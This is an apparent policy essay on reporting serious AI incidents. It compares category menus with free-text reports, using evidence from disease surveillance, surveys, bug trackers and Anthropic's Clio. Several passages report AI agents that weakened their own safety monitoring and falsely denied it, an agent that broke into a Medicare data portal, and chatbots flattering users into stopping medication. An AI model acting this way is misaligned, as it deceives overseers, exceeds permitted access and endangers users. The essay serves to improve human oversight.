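The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for the rules on reporting serious incidents. An amendment has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

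The Commission published a separate form for the most capable general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Developers update their reports every four weeks until they resolve the incident and file a final version within 60 days after that, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Developers rarely know in the first few days what caused an incident, so staged reports suit causes better than a menu they fill in once, which would preserve their first guess.

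California's form is the shortest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to collect four things, two of which call for a written explanation. Developers of *frontier models*, which the law defines by the amount of computing power used in training, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may amend a report if they learn more.

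Few people will read those explanations. Developers and members of the public submit them confidentially through a portal described on the California Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The office may share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) reports that trade secrets may be removed from those copies. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals and summaries once a year.

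The Legislature's reason for secrecy is that the reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That concern is fair for a report that explains how someone stole a dangerous model. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from rereading California's reports as Li and colleagues reread press accounts. If the office's categories prove too coarse, only officials will be able to recode the cases. The public won't see the reports' detailed accounts of causes, and the news articles it can read seldom mention them.

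### Incidents without a harm to report

A form's categories can take effect before anyone writes a word, because they determine which events people have to report. California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law's threshold for such a risk is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
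- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The epilepsy case almost certainly fits none of these. The form has room for the woman's account, but she would also have to explain why a single seizure qualifies, and the chatbot's developer would have no duty to report it.

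Failures that haven't hurt anybody are even harder to classify. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Some caused recognisable harm. In June, for example, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Most harm taxonomies have a privacy category, but it would record only what happened to the data, not why the agent broke in.

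Four days later OpenAI described two cases of a different kind, in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. A form with fields only for injuries and damage has no place to record this behaviour. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the EU's list of serious incidents consists of outcomes such as death, damage to health and violations of fundamental rights.

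California's fourth definition comes closest because it describes what the model did. But it applies only if the model used deception to get around the controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence and that the company had no satisfying explanation for it. A developer in that position would have to decide what the behaviour meant before knowing whether it had to file a report, although the report might help others understand the behaviour.

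The OECD's form could record these cases, since its severity levels include "hazard" and its types of harm include "other (specify)". The AI Incident Database could list them as issues, but neither can require developers to submit anything.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. It treats the level of harm that triggers a report as a design choice, and considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels and reports of near misses. A regulator could require reports of deaths and injuries, which it needs to count, and invite written accounts of anything else that worried a developer. California's law has a voluntary provision, but it only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, so it doesn't cover events that fall short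 of the four definitions.

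## Free text, categories and the detection of new kinds of failure

The first people to report a new kind of failure find no category for it, so they choose the one that seems closest. Their reports then join hundreds of others about older problems. An overseer's chance of noticing them depends largely on how many reports that category usually receives.

### Ten new reports among 400

Suppose a chatbot developer receives an average of 400 complaints a week under "health", and a new fault adds ten. If people complain independently, the weekly total follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here 20. The ten extra complaints therefore raise the total by only half a standard deviation. To reach a common alarm threshold of three standard deviations, the fault would have to produce about 60 complaints in a week.

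Now suppose the complaints include free text, and software sorts them into small clusters by what they describe. One cluster, about people whom the chatbot congratulated for stopping their medication, averages one complaint a week. The same ten reports raise it to eleven. The chance of reaching eleven in an ordinary week is

P(11 or more) = e^(−1) × (1/11! + 1/12! + 1/13! + …)

which is about one in 100 million. Neill (2012), in *New Directions in Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Surveillance*, gives a medical version of the argument. Ten extra cases of respiratory illness in an area might not be enough to reveal an outbreak, but ten patients who were all coughing up blood might be.

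A developer who watches more clusters will also see more false alarms, which makes the comparison less one-sided. If the menu has 14 categories averaging 400 complaints each, the developer receives 5,600 complaints a week. Spread over 5,600 clusters, they would average one per cluster. A threshold of three standard deviations above that average would be four complaints, and about 106 clusters would reach it in an ordinary week. Raising the threshold to nine would reduce false alarms to about one in three years, and the new fault would still need to add only eight complaints to a cluster, compared with 60 to a category.

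The second correction is that people may spread one failure across several categories. If 60% of complaints about flattery go under "health", 25% under "self-harm" and 15% under "other", it takes 100 complaints to add 60 to the "health" total. Combining the three categories doesn't help. Their total averages 1,200 with a standard deviation of 35, so an alarm would take 104 complaints. But software can also split a failure if people describe it in different words.

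| Where ten new complaints go | Usual number | New number | Chance of reaching it in an ordinary week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One category | 400 | 410 | 1 in 3 |
| Three categories, split 60/25/15 | 400 in the largest | 406 in the largest | 2 in 5 |
| One text cluster | 1 | 11 | 1 in 100 million |
| Two text clusters, split evenly | 1 in each | 6 in each | 1 in 1,700 for each cluster |

With 5,600 clusters, about three would reach six complaints by chance every week, so the new fault would be hard to pick out. Most of the advantage of text therefore depends on how well the software or a human reader recognises that differently worded complaints are about the same thing.

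Collecting more weeks of data can make up for dilution, but not for the loss that occurs when two causes fill every category in the same proportions. If the fault keeps adding ten complaints a week, the excess grows with the number of weeks while the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the "health" total reaches three standard deviations above its expected value after 36 weeks. This assumes that the underlying average stays at exactly 400 a week for most of a year. Real complaint totals also move with holidays, product launches and news coverage. If their standard deviation is twice what the Poisson distribution predicts, the developer has to wait 144 weeks.

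### Testing categories against text with invented outbreaks

Hospitals are a good place to test this argument. When a patient arrives at an American emergency department, a nurse writes down the main complaint in a few words, such as "cough and nasal congestion × 2 days". Health departments collect these notes and use software to sort them into *syndromes*, broad categories such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness. They then look for places where a syndrome is unusually common.

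Liu and Neill (2011), in *Detecting previously unseen outbreaks with novel symptom patterns*, compared this approach with one that groups the notes by their wording. They added simulated outbreaks to real emergency department data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and counted the days until each method raised an alarm. The text method learned *topics*, sets of words that tend to appear in the same notes, and assigned each note to the most likely one. It came in three versions, which Neill describes in more detail:

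- **Static:** the software learned 25 topics from old data and never changed them.
- **Dynamic:** it learned 25 new topics every day from the latest two weeks of notes.
- **Incremental:** it kept the 25 static topics and learned five more from recent notes, which had to differ from the old ones.

Liu and Neill built 55 of the outbreaks from diagnoses that fitted an existing syndrome. The others did not fit any existing syndrome, and included an invented disease that turned patients' noses green.

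| Days until detection | Syndromes | Static text | Dynamic text | Incremental text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outbreaks that fitted a syndrome | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Outbreaks with no syndrome | 10.9 on average | 6.4 for green noses | 5.3 for green noses | 5.6 for green noses |

The second row compares an average with a single example, but Neill gives averages for both. For outbreaks with no matching syndrome, the dynamic and incremental methods cut detection time from eleven days to five when each method was allowed one false alarm a month.

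This is unusually direct evidence of the strengths of both categories and free text. Categories found familiar problems about two days sooner, which Neill attributes to the medical knowledge built into the syndrome definitions, but text found unfamiliar ones about six days sooner. The text method also described what it found better. For one type of bleeding, it returned "rectal", "bleed" and "bleeding", while the syndrome method returned "hemorrhagic". In the green-nose outbreak, the dynamic and incremental versions picked out "green" and "nose". The static version raised an alarm only about a day after them, but it couldn't identify what was new because none of its topics described the symptom.

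Both methods started from the same nurses' notes, so the difference came from how software processed the text. A menu that reporters fill in themselves could lose more or less information than this, because they don't start from a written note.

A green nose is also close to an ideal case for a text method, because the symptom is visible, nobody else has it, and there are few ways to describe it. The result supports the arithmetic when the new reports share unusual words, but many new failures won't produce such reports.

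### Searching New York's emergency departments

Neill later worked on a much larger test with New York City's health department. Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, used more than 28 million emergency visits to 53 hospitals between 2010 and 2016. Their system, MUSES, looks for clusters that existing syndromes don't describe:

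1. The software learns 25 static topics from past notes. A topic gives every word a probability, so one about stomach illness might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea".
2. It holds these topics fixed and learns 25 *emerging topics* from the last three hours of notes.
3. It assigns each note to its most probable topic.
4. It counts the notes under each emerging topic in many overlapping groups of patients. A group might be all the men over 60 who arrived at one hospital in the past two hours.
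5. It gives each group a score that depends on how far the count exceeds the expected number.
6. It compares the highest score with scores from randomised data, which corrects for having searched so many groups.

The second step uses a *contrastive topic model*, which Maurya (2016) had described in *Semantic Scan*. The software repeatedly reassigns each word in a note to a topic, with a probability proportional to

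(how common the word is in the topic) × (how common the topic is in the note)

A familiar word such as "vomiting" usually goes to a static topic. Because the static topics can't change, the emerging topics fill up with new words and with familiar words in new combinations.

If C is the number of notes in a group and B the number expected, the score in the fifth step is

F = C × ln(C/B) + B − C

when C is larger than B, and zero otherwise. Eleven notes where the software expected one would score 16.4, while 410 where it expected 400 would score 0.12. To estimate B, the software uses the previous 28 days and gives extra weight to the same hour of the day.

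Nobles and colleagues compared MUSES with a method that looked for sudden increases in single words. They mixed the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method and asked health department staff to rate them without knowing which method had found them. Staff judged 320 of the MUSES clusters to be meaningful health events, compared with 246 from the keyword method. To find 100 meaningful events, a user would have had to look through 59 false alarms with MUSES and 125 with the keyword method. The single words flagged by the keyword method were often misspellings or common words such as "left".

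These results show that the way software groups free text matters a great deal. They aren't evidence that free text is better than categories, because both methods used the same text. Of the 200 highest-scoring MUSES clusters, staff rated 26 as highly relevant to public health and 102 as meaningful but not relevant, including 28 about motor vehicle accidents. The keyword method's top 200 contained 17 highly relevant clusters. Nobody had a full list of the events in those years, so the ratings don't show how many both methods missed.

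In the days after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, health department staff read through the emergency notes and saw more mentions of "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen", because clinics had closed and their patients were going to hospital for routine treatment. Staff created a new syndrome called "needs medication". When researchers later ran MUSES on the same week, it also found clusters about dialysis and methadone. This is a small example of people finding a new kind of problem in free text. They couldn't have noticed these words if the hospitals had sent only counts of the existing syndromes.

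### What user feedback added

In a second trial, staff could tell MUSES which clusters interested them. For every day from January to September 2016, they rated the five highest-scoring clusters from each of two versions, again without knowing which was which. They marked each cluster as something to monitor, something to ignore, or meaningless. One version stayed the same, while the other used the marks every two weeks to add monitored and ignored topics to its list.

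| Clusters found over nine months | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly relevant | 32 | 49 |
| From emerging topics | 32 | 31 |
| From monitored topics | None | 18 |
| Different kinds of relevant event | 18 | 24 |
| Similar to those already marked "to ignore" | 78 | 3 |

Feedback increased the number of highly relevant clusters by 53%. The second and third rows show that the versions with and without feedback found almost the same number through emerging topics. The additional clusters came from monitored topics, which work much like new categories. For instance, once staff had marked a cluster about carbon monoxide, the software needed fewer cases to detect the next one.

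The split isn't exact, because a cluster that matched a monitored topic might otherwise have formed an emerging topic. Feedback also made the detected events more varied, probably because ignoring the car accidents left more room for rarer events in each day's top five. Only the version with feedback found four children and an adult exposed to lead paint, and six people with anaemia who had taken synthetic marijuana. The version without feedback found three kinds of event that the other missed, including requests for dialysis.

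### A new disease with ordinary symptoms

Covid-19 was a harder test than a green nose because its early symptoms resembled flu. Nobles and colleagues expected many cases to end up under the static topics for coughs and fevers, so for this test they had MUSES search those topics too. When they ran it on New York's emergency notes from March to June 2020, at least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were related to Covid. The largest contained 164 patients who arrived at one hospital within 12 hours.

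Only 10 of the 29 clusters between 18 March and 5 April used the words "covid", "19" or "coronavirus". The others were ordinary complaints such as cough, fever and body aches. All but one of the 33 clusters came from emerging topics, even though the words were familiar. When enough patients arrived with the same complaints, the software learned a new topic that described them more precisely than the old ones did.

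Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026) describe MUSES in *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* as having found Covid clusters at an early stage. The dates don't really support this. New York confirmed its first case on 1 March, and the first clear cluster on the list of highest scores is from 18 March. A cluster from 17 March, labelled as smoke inhalation, probably included some Covid patients. There may have been weaker signs earlier that scored too low to be listed, but the list isn't evidence that the software would have warned the city in time.

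The test also didn't compare the system with the city's existing respiratory syndrome category. A count of respiratory cases will also rise when a disease sends hundreds of coughing people to hospital, and it might have risen just as soon. Nobles and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller outbreak with common symptoms could disappear into an existing topic, which is the kind of dilution the system was built to avoid.

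The developers of MUSES recommend using it alongside the existing syndrome categories and compulsory disease reports, which they expect to work better for known diseases. They also warn against treating the absence of a cluster as evidence that nothing is happening. Patients who stay at home don't appear in the notes, and if two hospitals use different terms for a new symptom, the software may split the cases between two topics and miss both.

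### Vomiting dogs

During the same winter, an outbreak among British dogs showed how well a broad category can work. Noble, Appleton and colleagues (2021), in *Using topic modelling for unsupervised annotation of electronic health records*, studied notes from a network of veterinary practices. The vets write a free-text account of each consultation and then have to choose one main complaint from a short list that includes "gastroenteric", "respiratory" and "tumour".

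In January 2020 the researchers heard anecdotes that more dogs than usual were suddenly vomiting. Records in the "gastroenteric" category confirmed the increase, and laboratory work pointed to a canine coronavirus as the likely cause. To test whether the written notes would have revealed the outbreak if the vets hadn't chosen categories, the researchers trained a model with 30 topics on 200,000 notes from before the outbreak and applied it to 3.5 million notes.

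During the outbreak, the daily counts for one topic, with words such as "vomiting" and "diarrhoea", had a correlation of 0.978 with those for the vets' category (1 is a perfect match). The text therefore reproduced what the category already showed. This is useful where nobody has coded the records, but the text didn't find anything the category had missed, because the new disease's main symptom was familiar and already on the vets' list, and they chose it correctly.

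The researchers also inserted six artificial outbreaks, each with 100 extra records a day for 60 days. The vets' categories inevitably showed all six, because the researchers had picked the extra records by category. The topics clearly showed the outbreaks of stomach and respiratory illness, and possibly the one of injuries, but not those of itching, tumours or kidney disease. This may be because the software was conservative, giving a main topic to only 28% of the notes, and because "tumour" covers many different illnesses, which vets describe in different words.

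The notes did contain problems that the list lacked, with separate topics for eye disease, dental disease, lameness and overgrown nails. A vet who saw a lame dog had to choose something like "other unwell", so a doubling of lameness could have gone unnoticed in the categories. Vets already knew about all of these problems, so a taxonomy can leave out common problems as well as new ones.

There is still little research on detecting new diseases this way. In December 2024, Martinez and colleagues searched for recent work that used software to read clinical records, and found only three papers on emerging diseases, one of them about MUSES. Another partly avoided the choice between categories and free text. The researchers used software to convert free-text patient care reports into standard findings, such as individual symptoms, and to calculate how well each day's findings fitted the known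 diseases. The software marked a day as unusual if a fit that poor had less than a 1% chance of occurring. Three or four days a year would meet that standard by chance, so the researchers looked for runs of unusual days. In old records, they found an outbreak of enterovirus D68 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had also detected. The standard findings are categories, but there are many of them and each patient can have several, so a new disease can stand out as an odd combination even if no single finding is new.

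### Survey questions with and without a list

In the hospital studies, a nurse writes a note and software assigns the category, but on most feedback forms the reporter has to choose it. Survey researchers have studied the effect of this by asking similar groups of people the same question in two forms. An *open* question lets people answer in their own words, and a *closed* question gives them a list of answers to choose from.

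*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they most wanted from a job. One group answered in their own words, while the other chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

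| What people most preferred | With the card | In their own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accomplishment (coded as "stimulating work" in the open version) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Advancement (coded as "opportunity for promotion") | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

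When people were asked about work and answered in their own words, nearly 60% said something that wasn't among the five options on the card. When people had the card, only 1% gave an answer outside those options. Most seem to have assumed that only the listed answers counted and picked the closest one.

The 1% is the most worrying figure for an overseer, because a developer who sees few people choose "other" might reasonably conclude that the taxonomy is complete. In this experiment, answers outside the list almost vanished, although more than half of people would have given one without the list. The card had no explicit "other" option, and adding one would probably have raised the figure. Even so, a small share of "other" answers is weak evidence that the list covers what people want to report.

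Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list's options based on what people had said in their own words, and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, so asking people first and then writing the options may not be enough. But the questions concerned values, and people can want almost anything. A list of the ways a payment can fail should be easier to complete.

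Open answers aren't always better. Only 2% of people mentioned promotion unprompted, but many of the rest may have wanted it and not thought to say so. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but this difference disappeared in the open answers. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that the closed version was sometimes more valid, both for classifying people and for showing how their answers related to other facts about them. A menu can remind a reporter of something worth mentioning, and it ensures that everyone has considered the same options.

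Schuman and Presser concluded that their results didn't strongly support open questions over closed ones. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), they still thought it would be a serious mistake to give up open questions, partly because researchers need them "to avoid missing new emergent categories". Haaland et al. (2026), in *Open-Ended Survey Data*, give economists a similar reason: researchers can ask an open question without knowing all the relevant answers beforehand.

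Polls about energy in the 1970s show how quickly the relevant answers can change. Gallup regularly asked Americans an open question about the country's most important problem. In late 1976, energy wasn't among the top seven or so answers. By March 1977, after a winter of fuel shortages in some regions, 23% of people named it, according to *Public perceptions of the energy problem* in Resources. Gallup didn't have to change its question to pick up the new concern. A pollster who had turned the autumn's top seven answers into a list would have left energy out, and if people had treated that list like the card about jobs, few would have named it.

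The open question detected a change in what people were thinking about, which isn't the same as a change in the energy supply. The government was publicising its coming energy programme at the time, and in another poll soon afterwards, about half of Americans said there was no real shortage. An overseer who reads free text faces the same difficulty. If a newspaper runs a story about chatbots that flatter people, complaints about flattery may jump the next day because users have learned a word for it. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that people complain independently, which isn't true after a news story.

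Geer (1991) found in an experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, that open answers on balance reflect people's important concerns, not just whatever comes to mind first. He also argued that closed questions had come to dominate surveys because open answers were harder and more expensive to analyse, not because they were worse measures.

### How much of this applies to AI systems

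The dilution calculation applies to AI complaints as well as to patients, since it depends only on the number of reports and how they are grouped. The hospital evidence supports it for problems with unusual descriptions. The surveys point to another loss that the hospital studies couldn't have found, because a person who chooses from a list may never put the unlisted answer into words. Together, the calculation and the evidence make a good case that an AI developer who collects only menu choices will be slow to notice a rare new failure, though they don't show how slow.

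Evidence from AI is less direct. Researchers have reread AI incident reports, and OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but neither the researchers nor OpenAI ran a controlled comparison of free text and categories.

A developer could use Liu and Neill's design to compare menus with free text. The developer could secretly introduce a harmless but odd fault for a few hundred volunteers, let half of them report problems through a menu and half in their own words, and mix the reports with ordinary complaints. Two teams would then look for anything new, with the same limit on false alarms. Reports written by the researchers would be a poor substitute, because they would probably have more words in common than real reports do.

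Text would probably do worse in such a test than it did in Pennsylvania, because chatbots differ from hospitals in several ways. Nurses use fairly standard vocabulary, and Nobles and colleagues also corrected spelling and expanded medical codes before analysis. A chatbot user may write only "this is wrong". Patients also usually know that they are ill, while a user misled by a chatbot may be pleased with the answer.

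People's words also reveal their symptoms more directly than they reveal the causes of AI failures. Suppose the same tendency to flatter leads a chatbot to praise a woman for stopping her epilepsy tablets, a man for a hopeless business plan and a student for a bad essay. Their complaints would share almost no nouns. A topic model that counts words would probably put them under medicine, money and education, much as a menu of categories would. To group them together, a reader has to recognise that the chatbot each time approved of something it should have questioned.

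Today's language models can make that connection far better than the topic models in these studies, which treat a note as a bag of words. This is the best reason to think that the hospital results underestimate how much free text could help AI oversight. But someone still has to decide which similarities matter. A model could just as plausibly group the three complaints by subject, by the resulting harm or by how angry the person was, and only one of those groupings would reveal the fault.

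AI developers have some advantages that hospitals lack. MUSES searched by hospital, age and sex because an outbreak often starts in one place or one group. A developer can search by model version, language, product and date, and usually has the conversation as well as the complaint. If ten users of a new version report the same odd behaviour on its release day, the developer can use the fixed fields to narrow the search and the text to learn what to look for.

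The number of people a failure affects matters too. An update reaches millions of people at once, so a common fault may double the "health" complaints overnight, and the developer will see the jump without reading any of them, much as the vets' list showed the rise in vomiting dogs. Text is most valuable for faults that affect a few people in a distinctive way, which are also the hardest to see in a category of 400. Some of these faults, such as encouraging a person to stop necessary medication, are serious enough that an overseer shouldn't wait for 60 reports.

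## The costs of free text and ways to combine it with categories

Free text can reveal a rare new failure only if somebody reads it, and Wikipedia found this hard to arrange. Readers could already rate articles with stars when the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, began developing a new version of its Article Feedback Tool in late 2011. The new form asked readers whether they had found what they were looking for and gave them a box for comments. Volunteer editors were meant to use the comments to improve the articles.

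The Wikimedia Foundation's *Article feedback/Version 5/Report* describes more than a million comments on the English, French and German sites, and 70% of survey respondents liked the feedback tool. But on average, editors marked only 12% of posts as useful and 17% as inappropriate. On the English site, they left about 560,000 of the 672,000 comments unreviewed. One lesson the Foundation's staff recorded was "Nobody likes a pile of homework". In February 2013, 63% of the English editors who took part in a consultation opposed using the tool widely, and the Foundation removed it from the English and French sites in March 2014.

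The comments may have been better than the 12% suggests. English editors featured or resolved more than half of the comments they did review, perhaps because they chose the promising ones. On the French site, where editors reviewed three-quarters of the comments, the figure was about 15%. Oliver Keyes, who worked with editors on the project, told The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that editors had rated between 30% and 60% of feedback as useful. He said there were "probably not" enough people to moderate and answer all of it.

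Hospitals have the same problem even though they pay their staff. According to *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, the UK's national reporting system received 492,526 incident reports between April and June 2015, more than manual reviewers could keep up with. At four minutes per report, reading them all once would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 60 people working full time for those three months. *Automatic Incident Triage in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System* notes that reports of minor incidents pile up when hospitals lack qualified readers.

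Readers also have to agree on how to interpret free text. In *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety*, a study in UK hospitals, patients filed 1,155 incident reports, and clinicians classified 35% of them as safety incidents. In the first round of sorting, the reviewers agreed on only 62% of the reports.

Some accounts will be false. A group that wants to damage a competitor can organise thousands of thumbs-down clicks, and with a language model it can now produce thousands of differently worded complaints with little more effort. But detailed accounts are easier to check. If a woman writes that a chatbot praised her for stopping her epilepsy tablets, the developer can look for the praise in the stored conversation.

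### What people leave out of a blank box

Many people skip questions that ask them to write. In Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, the share of people who skipped an open question ranged from 3% to just over 50%. Pew explains that fewer people skip closed questions because choosing an option takes less effort.

The people who do write aren't a fair sample either, because those who are less fluent in the form's language are more likely to leave the box empty. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written comment also shows how well the person writes, so a busy reader may take a polished complaint about a trivial fault more seriously than a confusing account of an injury.

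Even people who are willing to report leave out facts until someone asks about them. In *How experiences become data*, Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013) studied people in two trials of a malaria drug. Trial staff first asked a general question about the participants' health and treatments, then went through a checklist. The researchers later interviewed some of the people whose answers had changed. The table shows what each step added among the 18 South African participants.

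| What participants reported | General question | Added by the checklist | Added by the interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health problems during the trial | 23 | 20 | 1 |
| Medicines and other treatments | 17 | 23 | 4 |
| Earlier health problems | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Participants had forgotten things, thought them irrelevant or been afraid to mention them, and some didn't know the names of their medicines. The checklist always came second, so the extra time to think may explain part of its advantage. Trial staff also rated every additional health problem during the trial as mild and unlikely to be related to the drug.

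Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health in order to collect information* reviewed 33 studies of this kind. Where the reviewers could calculate a comparison, the share of people who reported at least one problem when asked an open question was 12% to 64% of the share who did so when given a checklist. For example, if 50% of people reported a problem on a checklist, 6% to 32% would report one in answer to an open question.

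Six of the studies suggested that open questions tend to bring out the more severe or bothersome problems, while the checklist adds milder ones. Open questions would then suit an overseer who wants to hear about the worst failures first. But in two other studies, some quite severe problems came up only in an interview. Cochrane concludes that the methods may work best together. *Patient-Reported Questionnaires to Identify Adverse Drug Reactions* similarly recommends a thorough list of side effects plus a chance to report others.

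A list can also prompt answers that aren't quite true. *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality* compared ways of asking doctors what they would check before prescribing a drug that dampens the immune system. When doctors answered in their own words, 50.4% named every item on a short checklist, compared with 84.0% and 95.0% on two closed questionnaires. The list may have reminded doctors of tests they do order, or it may have shown them the right answer. Similarly, a menu option such as "The chatbot encouraged me to do something dangerous" could remind a chatbot user of something that happened or prompt an answer that isn't quite true.

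### Reports filed under the wrong heading

Software projects have collected categories and text together for decades, so researchers can check the categories against the text. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) reread 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source projects, along with their discussions and, where necessary, the code changes. They judged that 42.6% of the reports had the wrong type. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as feature requests or documentation fixes.

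Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports are mislabeled because users tend to call any problem a bug, many tracking systems select "bug" by default, and developers have little reason to correct the label once they have solved the problem. The researchers also defined the correct type by the work the report eventually required, which a reporter often can't know in advance.

Feature requests were labeled more accurately when the tracker offered more types. Two of the projects used Bugzilla, which had fewer types by default, so people with a request that wasn't a bug had little choice but to call it a feature request. Between 57% and 60% of the feature requests in those projects had the wrong type, compared with 0% to 9% in the three projects that used Jira. But part of the confusion had moved to Jira's extra "improvement" type, where 61% of the reports belonged elsewhere, most often under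 feature requests.

These errors affected research that relied on the labels. On average, 39% of the files that the original labels marked as defective had never had a bug. Herzig and colleagues could correct the labels only because the projects had kept the text, and the work took them 725 hours, at about four minutes per inspection.

A wrong category does more damage when it determines whether anyone reads the text. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, Hope, Bowers and colleagues (2026) examined reports from England and Wales about injected medicines for dying patients. They randomly sampled 1,000 reports that staff had filed as "no harm", of which 388 met the study's criteria. The written account described harm in 107 of those (28%). One nurse had given a patient 15 mg of an antipsychotic drug instead of 1.5 mg, and the patient died within hours. The researchers reclassified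 the case as a death that the error had caused or hastened.

Most of the harm was mild, and the reporting system's definitions of harm didn't explicitly include psychological harm. That omission can't explain all the mislabeled reports, because only 43 of the 107 described psychological harm. Health services with limited staff have to prioritize reports marked as harmful, so staff were less likely to read the text that would have corrected the category. Software could now catch many of these contradictions by comparing each account with its label and sending the mismatches to a person.

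### How software can group a hundred thousand conversations

Language models have made the first reading of a large collection very cheap. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in people's conversations with Claude without having employees read them. It works as follows:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and briefly answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
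2. Software turns each of these summaries into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description. Another check removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
5. A model arranges the clusters into broader groups, which analysts can browse.

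For the second step, Clio uses an algorithm called *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

|x₁ − c(x₁)|² + |x₂ − c(x₂)|² + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the embeddings and c(x) is the centre nearest to x.

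Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of average length, at 2024 prices. At that rate, one pass through the hospital reports that would have taken 33,000 hours to read would cost about $240. People would still have to investigate the findings.

The researchers checked Clio's accuracy in several ways:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Whether summaries of 200 conversations were accurate | 96% |
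| Whether 5,904 conversations belonged in their clusters | 97% |
| Recovering 20 ordinary topics from 19,476 invented conversations | 94% |
| Recovering 18 worrying topics from 19,488 invented conversations | 84% |

These are good results for counting topics, but they show less about discovering new ones. In the last two tests, the researchers supplied the list of correct topics, and each topic had roughly 1,000 conversations, while a new failure may first appear in only ten.

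Anthropic's own use of Clio provides some evidence that it can find new problems. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and missed translations of sexually explicit material. Nobody knows how many problems Clio missed, so these examples don't show how often it finds new ones.

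Software can also match a new report to an old case. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to compare news reports with entries in the AI Incident Database. When the model had each report's title and full description, the right incident was among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time. With the title alone, this fell to 77.2%, so removing the descriptions made misses about 13 times as common. The model did slightly better on reports with shorter descriptions, so the advantage didn't come from length itself.

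Hospitals can use free text to recover facts missing from their structured records. Martinez and colleagues describe a classifier that searched more than 187,000 messages from patients and found 3,048 that confirmed a Covid-19 infection. For nearly 98% of these messages, the patient's record contained no other note of a positive result. The classifier was built to detect a disease that already had a name, so this is evidence that text improves the count of something already known.

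### Where the odd detail disappears again

Suppose the woman writes that the chatbot said it was proud of her for stopping her tablets, and a model summarises her complaint as "User received unsafe advice about medication". A reviewer would mark that summary as accurate, although it leaves out the flattery. Clio's 96% therefore doesn't measure how often summaries keep the detail that would reveal a new failure. The main error reviewers found was that summaries of long conversations sometimes omitted some of the user's requests.

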